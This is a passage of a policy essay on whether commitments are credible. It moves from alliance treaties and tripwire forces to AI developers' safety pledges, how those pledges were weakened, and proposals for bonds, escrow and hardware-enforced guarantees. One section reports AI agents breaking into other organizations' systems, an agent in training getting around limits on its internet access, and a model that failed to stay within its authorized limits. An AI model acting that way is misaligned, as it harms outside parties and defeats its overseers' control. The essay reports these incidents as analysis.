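But Johnson had decided in 1964 to intervene in Vietnam, partly because of the same pact. He knew that its wording would let him stay out, but he felt unable to use that loophole. Reiter treats this as an exception. It also shows that a loophole protects a government's reputation only if others accept the excuse, so a treaty may bind a leader more tightly than its text requires.

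Reiter finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, once he allows for the flexible wording. This record is less impressive because the treaties did not require members to fight, so a member could stay out of a war without breaking one.

#### Small forces and automatic retaliation

During the Cold War, the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that was far too small to stop a Soviet attack. Many people thought it served as a tripwire, since the deaths of American soldiers would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Reiter argues that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy didn't send small forces to Europe for this purpose. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the American government took steps to make such deaths less likely, which would be strange if it had wanted a tripwire. The United States also withdrew its military advisers from Ukraine shortly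 before Russia invaded.

In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Reiter and Poast conclude that small forces do little to deter attacks, and advise sending enough troops to change the local balance of power. In a shorter article, *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021), they explain that an attacker may strike anyway if it can win quickly. Even if it is certain that the United States will respond, it may expect to seize the territory before American reinforcements arrive. A small force might still discourage a full invasion if large reinforcements were close behind it, but much of the deterrence would then come from the reinforcements.

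The most extreme way for a state to tie its hands would be to let a machine decide whether to retaliate. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a computer will set off a device that destroys humanity if anyone attacks, and no human can stop it. Reiter concludes that no state has tried to make its threats credible in this way. Many people believe that the Soviet Union did so with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, but Reiter concludes that Perimeter never gave a computer the power to start a nuclear war. He also expects governments to keep refusing to do this as artificial intelligence improves, though his evidence comes mostly from a time when computers were much less capable.

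### Commitments that are credible enough

A commitment can deter without being certain, as in the earlier example of the nuclear-armed ally with a 3 percent chance of joining in. Reiter accepts this, and argues that when governments do tie their hands, they try to make the threat just credible enough to work. He also thinks alliances matter mainly because they let armies prepare together in peacetime, which makes the allies stronger whether or not it gives them more to lose by deserting.

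If Reiter is right about the treaties, the pacts that Fuhrmann and Sechser credit with preventing attacks had loopholes too. This counts against the strong claim, since governments can apparently deter attackers without making their promises close to irreversible. But it also makes Reiter's thesis harder to test. A pact with an escape clause still adds something to the penalty for deserting an ally, so people might disagree about whether it ties a government's hands loosely or not at all.

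Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book. Gleditsch, reviewing it for the *Journal of Peace Research*, agrees that the historical record contains essentially no successful brinkmanship, meaning attempts to win concessions by creating a risk of accidental war. He adds that scholars should worry if they can't find clear examples of leaders who suffered audience costs for backing down. However, leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so punishments could be rare even if the penalty is real. The publisher also quotes Fuhrmann, who calls the book persuasive on how rarely countries tie their hands. Praise on a publisher's page is weak evidence, but it is interesting from someone whose own study used defense pacts as its example of tied hands.

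### Why a threat is easier to back than a promise

A defense pact contains a threat to a possible attacker and a promise to an ally, and the defender has to fight only if the threat fails. Similarly, in Martin's sanctions cases, a leading country doesn't have to punish another country if the threat of punishment works. If it succeeds by promising a reward, however, it has to deliver the reward. Anyone who makes a promise therefore has to set aside the means to keep it.

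An owner can judge a builder by the houses he has finished, but a successful threat is never carried out, so a record of successful threats reveals little about whether the defender would have kept its word. Forty years of peace could mean that the defender would have fought, or that it would have deserted its ally but the attacker didn't risk finding out. Attackers that do strike may already have had reason to doubt the defender, so the wars that occur probably make allies look less reliable than they are.

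Allies hope never to test a promise of defense, and even large troop deployments may not convince them that it would be kept. *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a Japan Up Close article, describes how West German leaders in the 1960s saw many signs that the United States might pull back, despite the large American force in Europe. South Korea's government drew a similar conclusion when Richard Nixon unexpectedly withdrew an American division. The worst fears proved wrong, as the United States kept large forces in both countries.

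The doubts have since returned. *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, warned that American nuclear protection was losing credibility as the Trump administration openly reconsidered its alliances, and that Japan and South Korea had begun to treat their own nuclear weapons as a legitimate option. The treaties protecting those two countries had stayed the same through the change of administration.

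## What happened to AI developers' safety pledges

Like alliance treaties, AI developers' safety pledges have mostly carried no penalty that a court could impose. Since 2023, companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in some cases, stop development if they couldn't make it safe. None of the pledges described here came with a bond, so B was zero in the incentive condition. A developer that broke its pledge risked only its reputation with its customers, employees and regulators.

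### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

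In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

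The average company earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24, and Apple did worst with 4. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
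| Red-team models | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full credit. The eight that make them averaged 84 percent. The study gives two figures for model weights, and the difference seems to depend on whether Palantir received zero or full credit.

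Companies did best where keeping the promise was good for business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. This fits the weak claim, since a company has reason to keep a promise that helps its business even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a zero can mean that a company did the work without disclosing it. It might have good reason not to, since describing how it guards its model weights could help a thief. Some promises were also too vague to break. For example, the companies promised to "protect children", and Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

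The commitments also covered fewer models than they seemed to. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best model. A company that released no such model could score badly without breaking a promise.

A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show which actions they wouldn't have taken otherwise.

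### Promises to stop

A promise to pause development costs far more to keep than a promise to publish a report. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached dangerous thresholds.

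Those four developers received the four highest overall grades, from C+ for Anthropic to D+ for Meta. DeepSeek, which received a failing grade, had published no safety framework and so had no such pledge to weaken. Counting broken promises would therefore make DeepSeek look better than developers that had made pledges and later weakened them.

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its reviewers chose their own weightings, so the grades are best read as expert opinion. But anyone can check the companies' retreat from pause pledges by comparing successive versions of their policies. Anthropic's retreat is the best documented.

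### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied required safeguards to what a model could do. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that this system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety work fell behind. It was more direct in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, calling the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

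One of the two ways Anthropic could get out of its commitments was to change the policy. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) described a framework that "will evolve over time", and it always kept the power to revise its commitments, like the builder whose contract lets him cancel on a month's notice.

The other exception concerned competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how it broadened. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote to the second version of the policy, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

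#### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company introduced its third level of safeguards, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It couldn't establish that its model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with giving it a reason to develop these filters, and says it introduced the safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. Other developers adopted similar policies, and governments have since begun to require them by law.

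Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer contained the general commitment to pause. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did. It turned more demanding future safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic also made new promises, mostly about disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Outsiders must review the report if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic must also publish a list of safety goals and its progress toward them, but it says the goals are not "hard commitments". The policy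 kept changing and had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that a developer that stops alone may not make the world safer. If others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic also found that the thresholds were harder to recognize than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Slower studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain evidence was a poor basis for that.

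Finally, some of the future safeguards might have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from government agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, also says the old policy discouraged honest assessment. Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and at the higher levels, finding that one had could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

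Suppose that a pause would cost a developer $100 million, while declaring a threshold crossed and then carrying on would cost it $150 million in damaged trust. Once it has declared the threshold crossed, the developer will pause, because pausing costs less. But it can avoid both losses by deciding that the evidence is unclear and declaring nothing, so raising the penalty to $500 million doesn't help. With no penalty, it could have reported the danger and carried on without losing money, and the public would at least have learned about the danger.

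This is a serious problem for the strong claim. When the promiser decides whether its own promise has come due, a heavier penalty for breaking it can leave the promiser's behavior unchanged and make its reports less reliable. Having someone else decide would help, but they would face the same unclear evidence.

Karnofsky also argued that a binding commitment about a fast-changing technology can force a company to do something expensive that barely improves safety. He thought a pause might even backfire by making Anthropic look alarmist and helping its rivals raise money. Governments that avoid binding alliances for fear of fighting the wrong war have much the same worry.

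#### The critics' reply

Critics answered that other people had relied on the pledge. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked how far Anthropic had broken promises or benefited from other people acting on them.

If the critics are right, Anthropic may have gained recruits and goodwill in 2023 on the strength of its word alone, and it didn't have to give them back in 2026. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what or who had relied on it. He also said that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim when he helped develop the idea of such policies. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

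Anthropic's own descriptions of the policy support the critics on that point. The 2023 statement described the commitment to pause as the policy's most notable part, and a reader would hardly have guessed how much depended on the power to revise it. But Anthropic hadn't hidden that power, and it announced the change before the policy required any pause.

Close observers seem to have expected little from the pledge. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In a comment in the LessWrong edition of Mowshowitz's article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader there asked for evidence that he had expressed this doubt beforehand. As with the £3 bond in the escrow experiment, some people trusted the pledge more than the promiser's incentives justified.

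Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it, because they thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a commitment it wouldn't follow. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and would have caused more alarm than a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the model's release. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals.

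### OpenAI's promised computing power

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already made such a promise. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after it began. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests.

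Computing power is easier to measure than the adequacy of a safeguard, but the promise was still hard to check. Kahn's sources said nobody had made clear how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent, or whether it would provide an equal share each year or most of it at the end. If OpenAI could leave most of it until the fourth year, nobody could prove a breach before 2027. Outsiders also couldn't see how the company divided its computing power, so they had to rely on people who had left the company or spoke anonymously.

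The promise should have become easier to keep over time, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and didn't grow with later purchases. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the full amount promised would be only 2 percent of the new total. But computing power was most valuable to OpenAI's other teams in the first year, when the safety team was asking for it. A quarterly schedule with published accounts would have shown much sooner whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

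### OpenAI's nonprofit control and profit cap

OpenAI also made a promise through its legal structure. It began as a nonprofit and created a business in 2019 to raise money. In *OpenAI LP* (2019), it said that the nonprofit's board would control the business and that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

Control by the nonprofit gave the final decision to people who weren't supposed to put investors first. The cap reduced what investors could gain if the company put profit ahead of safety. This lowered g in the incentive condition, so a smaller penalty or a weaker reputation would be enough to satisfy it.

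But the investors who stood to gain most from removing the cap were also supplying money that OpenAI wanted. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, disclosed in 2025 that its investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore risked losing up to $20 billion if it kept its structure, and it had posted no bond that it would forfeit by restructuring.

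In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. After criticism, and talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It still planned to replace the capped profits with ordinary shares.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the business and kept the power to appoint the business's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose job includes protecting charitable assets, agreed not to object after securing conditions on safety and the nonprofit's powers.

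OpenAI's nonprofit would have received the profits above the cap but accepted shares instead, a renegotiation of the kind Schelling described. OpenAI did keep its promise of nonprofit control, which outside officials had pressed it to keep. This suggests that a third party with the power to object can make a commitment harder to undo, although OpenAI might have kept nonprofit control because of public criticism alone.

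### Promises that depend on rivals

Many pledges now release a developer if its rivals don't show the same restraint. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy starts with weaker commitments and has Anthropic accept stronger ones in particular circumstances. In two of those circumstances, the policy can require Anthropic to delay a highly capable model, which it defines roughly as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

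- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

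If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The second commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models has good safeguards. Suppose there are four such competitors, and Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of getting that evidence for each. If these chances are independent, it will have evidence about all four only 24 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the commitment doesn't apply, even if all four are being careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. A clause that required a delay unless there was strong evidence of a careless competitor would still bind the developer when evidence was missing.

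Clauses like these make it easier to promise something. A developer might sensibly refuse to pause alone if that would cost $100 million and achieve little, but agree to pause along with its rivals if that would cost $20 million and achieve a lot. However, if every developer promises to pause once the others do, they can all carry on without breaking their promises. The alliance treaties that Reiter studied had similar loopholes.

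Recent calls for restraint have also been conditional. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they supported having an option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But each wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to stop first, and none specified what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

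### Developers that paused anyway

Events in August and September 2026 complicate this picture because developers stopped valuable work even though they had posted no bond and their rivals carried on. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28.

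Anthropic's models breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI stopped the training run and paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

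These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop alone. They also show that developers may act cautiously without a bond. It is less clear that the developers were keeping promises, because a company whose software breaks into other companies' systems may face lawsuits, official investigations and lost customers. If releasing a model would earn $2 billion but cost the company $3 billion in expected harm, it will hold the model back whatever it has promised.

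The August pauses were also a response to danger that was already visible. Anthropic's old pledge was meant to work earlier, when a model had reached a threshold but hadn't yet harmed anyone. The pauses lasted weeks, while Karnofsky thought meeting the old policy's highest standards might require a pause of years.

OpenAI's handling of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is a better test of a written policy. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework, and had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that level. So a developer can announce that it has crossed a threshold even when doing so is inconvenient. But OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, limiting its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group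 of testers, so the declaration was a much smaller setback than the long pause Anthropic had feared.

### What the record can show without bonded pledges

Researchers can't test whether bonds would have made a difference, because there is no group of similar bonded pledges to compare with the unbonded ones. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 won't provide one, since it is also voluntary.

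The four weakened pause pledges are also not independent tests, because many developers modeled their policies on Anthropic's and all of them faced the same competitors and political climate. Once one developer weakened its pledge, the others could follow its example and use it to justify weakening their own.

The closest thing to a comparison is between two promises Anthropic made. It introduced its third level of safeguards, at what it called a reasonable cost, but withdrew its commitment to the higher levels, which might have required it to stop for years. Its reputation was at stake in both cases. The weak claim predicts this result if losing that reputation would have been worse for Anthropic than keeping the first promise, but not as bad as keeping the second. However, the higher levels may also have been impossible to reach, in which case a larger penalty could not have made a developer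 reach them, and it could only have paused or paid the penalty.

A bond might also have deterred Anthropic from making the pledge at all. Karnofsky has said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design in 2023 if he had known how hard such policies would be to revise. Without the original pledge, Anthropic might not have built its filters against weapons misuse when it did. But a smaller promise that Anthropic couldn't withdraw might have misled fewer people.

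Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it required a pause, so nobody saw whether the company would have paused. A developer that revises its promises early enough may never break one, and its record then gives little evidence of how reliable its next promise is.

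## Whether bonds and escrow could back an AI safety pledge

Nobody has yet seen how an AI developer behaves with a bond at stake. The evidence from other fields applies to AI only if five conditions hold. Outsiders must be able to verify a breach, and a breach must be likely to be discovered. A neutral party must hold the money. The bond must be large compared with what the developer would gain by breaking the pledge. The parties also need a way to change the pledge when the facts change.

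The table applies these conditions to a pledge to publish a safety evaluation by a set date and to a pledge never to deploy an unsafe model.

| Condition | Publish an evaluation by June 30 | Never deploy an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can verify a breach | Yes, if the pledge names the tests | Rarely, because experts disagree about what is safe |
| A breach is likely to come to light | Yes, since a missing report is obvious | Uncertain, especially if the developer uses the model only internally |
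| A neutral party can hold the money | An escrow agent can check a date and a list of tests | The holder would have to judge disputed science |
| The bond can exceed the gain | Probably, since the developer gains a few months at most | Doubtful, since the developer might gain a lasting lead |
| The parties can change the pledge | They can replace an outdated test | They would have to agree again on what "unsafe" means |

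A bond suits a pledge to publish results on time, but that pledge is less important than one to withhold a model if the results are alarming. A developer could publish alarming results on time and still release the model.

### What counts as a breach

Developers' safety policies rely heavily on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, like Anthropic's promise to add safeguards if a model could help people make biological weapons. Outsiders can often check whether a developer has added the safeguards, but not whether the model was dangerous enough to require them. In 2025, several developers said they couldn't rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed a threshold. An escrow agent told to pay out if the model was dangerous wouldn't have known whether to pay.

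One solution is to pledge a procedure. The developer could promise that an outside evaluator will have 30 days with each new model, run named tests and publish the results before release. Releasing the model on day 20 would be an obvious breach. The pledge has to name the tests, because otherwise the developer could keep it by choosing tests that it knows the model will pass.

Pledges to slow down also vary in how easy they are to check. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares six rules for pacing a developer. A minimum share of computing power for safety research requires agreement on how to classify that computing power, which OpenAI's 20 percent pledge lacked. For a pause, inspectors would have to confirm that dedicated work on new capabilities had stopped. Another rule would restrict a developer's AI research to older models, with a nine-month lag in one example, so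 inspectors would have to find out which model the researchers were using. A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe is closest to what people worry about, but a bondholder could enforce it only if everyone accepted the same estimate of that risk.

### Who would hold the money

A bank could hold the bond, but someone would have to tell it whether the developer had kept its word. A federal agency has authority to investigate, but developers may not consider it neutral. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from an American advocacy group, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models on unspecified criteria. A developer that expected an agency to treat its bond the same way would see a high risk of wrongful forfeiture. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays is biased towards leniency, since it may want to keep the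 client.

The choice of who receives a forfeited bond also matters. If rivals received it, they would have a reason to allege breaches. If it went to a charity with no role in the process, the charity couldn't object if the developer negotiated its way out. Instead, a panel of evaluators could decide for a fixed fee, and the money could go to a public research fund that has no vote but can appeal if the panel excuses a breach. The panel then wouldn't profit from declaring a breach, and the fund would have a reason to resist a private deal.

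### How large the bond would have to be

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $65 billion. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had topped that figure by the end of July. The other figures in this example are assumptions, except for the legal limits on fines.

The developer has promised to publish an evaluation before it releases its next model. Keeping the promise would delay the release by a quarter and cost it 10 percent of that quarter's revenue, or about $1.6 billion. If breaking the promise makes it 50 percentage points more likely to lose its bond and reputation, the incentive condition requires the two together to be worth about $3.25 billion, or 5 percent of its annual revenue.

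The table shows how that figure changes with the quality of enforcement. It assumes that the developer's reputation for keeping promises is worth $1 billion, that the bond lasts a year and that the money could have earned 5 percent elsewhere.

| Pledge | Chance of forfeiture after a breach | Chance of wrongful forfeiture | Bond and reputation required | Average cost to a developer that keeps its word |
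|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: named tests by a set date | 95% | 1% | $1.7 billion | $54 million |
| Middling: an "adequate" evaluation | 55% | 5% | $3.25 billion | $275 million |
| Vague: no unsafe deployment | 25% | 15% | $16.25 billion | $3.2 billion |

An honest developer would spend twice as much on making the vague pledge credible as it would lose from the delay, so it would presumably refuse. Making the clear pledge credible would cost it less than 0.1% of its revenue.

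The assumed gain of $1.6 billion may be too low. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years. If a developer has to pay for chips whether or not it has a new model to sell, a delay costs it more than the lost sales alone.

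For comparison, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If we treat the $65 billion as turnover, the limit is about $1.95 billion. This would be enough on its own to deter a breach of the clear pledge, if the law imposed the same duty and the Commission always sought the maximum. For the middling pledge, it would fall slightly short even with the $1 billion in reputation added. But the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, which can be much lower than current turnover if a company is growing quickly. If the developer's turnover that year was only $10 billion, the limit would be $300 million.

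#### A bond that shrinks as the developer grows

Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty with an American promise not to threaten rivals with powerful AI, and call it the power shift problem. A sum that seems enormous today might look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The gain from breaking the promise may grow too, because a country with overwhelming power has less to fear from other countries' anger.

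Sunk costs wouldn't help, in their view, because an aggressive state would pay them as readily as a restrained one. Even a sincere government might become more aggressive once domination was possible.

Companies are subject to courts and are unlikely to dominate the world, so the problem is less severe for them. Still, if the developer's revenue doubled within a year, the gain from an early release would also double, and $3.25 billion would no longer be enough. The contract could set the bond at 5 percent of current revenue and require the developer to top it up every quarter. This would keep the bond large enough during ordinary growth, but not if releasing a model first were worth more than everything the developer had earned before.

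Patell and Guest raise three further questions about escrow. The first is when to return the money, since a state could wait until it had its deposit back and then break its promise. The second is how much to deposit, since the sums that would deter an aggressive state may be politically impossible. The third is how to stop a powerful state from seizing the deposit by force. A publication pledge largely avoids the timing question because the escrow agent can return the money once the report is out, but a pledge never to do something has no such natural end.

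One proposal is to use computing power as the deposit. The United States could place AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A developer could do something similar by keeping some of its chips in a data center run by a neutral company. The developer would lose less by tying up chips that it could still use than by tying up cash. However, the data center's owner would need the right to cut off the developer's access, and the developer would need to trust the owner not to do this without cause.

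### Who would put up the money

CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals devotes one of its three case studies to companies that develop language models. Its examples of costs include public commitments to test models, investment in testing facilities, tools that track how data centers use their chips, and research on interpretable models. None of these is a bond. Interpretability research comes closest to the builder's roof timbers, because it could make a later promise to explain a model's behavior cheaper to keep. But a developer could also use that research to improve its products, so it might lose little by breaking the promise.

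Outside investors could put up the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would place money in a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurred, the entity would use the money to pay for the damage. The proposal estimates that five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

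In this arrangement the investors, not the developer, lose the money after a disaster, so it is closer to insurance than to a bond on a promise. It could even make a developer less careful. To counter this, the proposal ties the developer's payments to an independent rating of its safety practices. But if a poor rating raised the yearly payment from 10 to 14 percent on $100 million of cover, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, which would hardly affect a decision worth $1.6 billion.

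The information that the bonds reveal could be more useful than the penalty. Investors would want outside audits and published measures of risk before buying the bonds. If nobody bought them at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Sureties reveal risk in a similar way when they refuse to back a weak builder.

The proposal also suggests triggering payment in two steps, with a specified technical failure moving money into escrow and a court ruling releasing it. It combines the two because court rulings are accurate but slow, while measurable events are quick but may not reliably indicate a catastrophe. An industry-wide trigger would avoid arguments about which company was to blame, but would weaken each company's reason to be careful.

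A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what the responsible company can pay. This would address the judgment-proof problem and give each developer a financial reason to monitor the others, which could provide some of the scrutiny that a surety gives a builder. But a developer that discovered a rival's recklessness would need some power to stop it or a way to leave the arrangement.

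### What a court would enforce

A developer that promised its customers $3.25 billion if it published a report late might never have to pay. Few customers could show that a late report had cost them anything, and American courts don't enforce contractual penalties far above a reasonable estimate of the loss.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large a penalty courts will enforce when a company sells AI-assisted work and promises that capable humans are checking it. The penalty has to be large enough to compensate the customer on average, but no larger than the company can pay or a court will enforce. If a customer would lose $1 million from an undetected error and could prove the company's failure half the time, the company would have to promise to pay $2 million. If the court enforced only the actual loss, the customer would recover $500,000 on average, and customers couldn't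 use the promise to tell careful companies from careless ones.

English courts can enforce a penalty that exceeds compensation if it protects a legitimate interest beyond compensation. In Bauer's model, courts recognize such an interest in human oversight only if large penalties help customers identify careful companies. Companies' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If companies expect courts to enforce large penalties, their pledges are informative, which gives courts an interest to protect. If they expect courts to award only compensation, their pledges don't help customers identify careful companies, so courts have no such interest to protect.

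Insurance matters because it determines how much companies can afford to promise. In Bauer's model, if insurers withdraw for long enough, large pledges stop being credible and courts go back to enforcing only compensation. The courts continue to do this even after the insurers return. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the model instead of estimating it from court decisions, and knows of no court that has recognized this interest. The model is best read as a warning that a market for large pledges could be fragile.

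There are at least two ways around the limit on penalties. A legislature could authorize a regulator to require the bond and keep it after a breach, as Texas does with oil wells. Or the developer could write the cost into its prices, for example through contracts that give customers a discount until the evaluation appears. If every customer had such a contract, a discount of a little over 10 percent lasting one quarter would cancel the $1.6 billion gain from releasing early. Bauer likewise points out that companies can replace a penalty with an ordinary obligation, at the cost of drafting it.

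### Building the pledge into the chips

If AI chips blocked whatever a developer had promised not to do, the size of the bond would be irrelevant. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can monitor and restrict the chip's work. The enclosure would erase the secret keys inside if anyone tampered with it.

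A developer could use this system to bind itself for a fixed time. For example, it might set its chips to reject any training run above a certain size for six months, and even the developer could not remove the rule until the six months were over. Other developers could verify that the rule was in force without seeing what else the chips were doing.

Two rivals could each agree to bind themselves if the other did. Because it would be hard to program the chips to make one side's commitment depend on the other's, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the rivals take turns binding a few chips at a time. This resembles Schelling's advice to split a large promise into small steps. The rivals could also renew their commitments well before they expired. If both always renewed a six-month commitment with three months left, each would have three months' warning that the other planned to stop.

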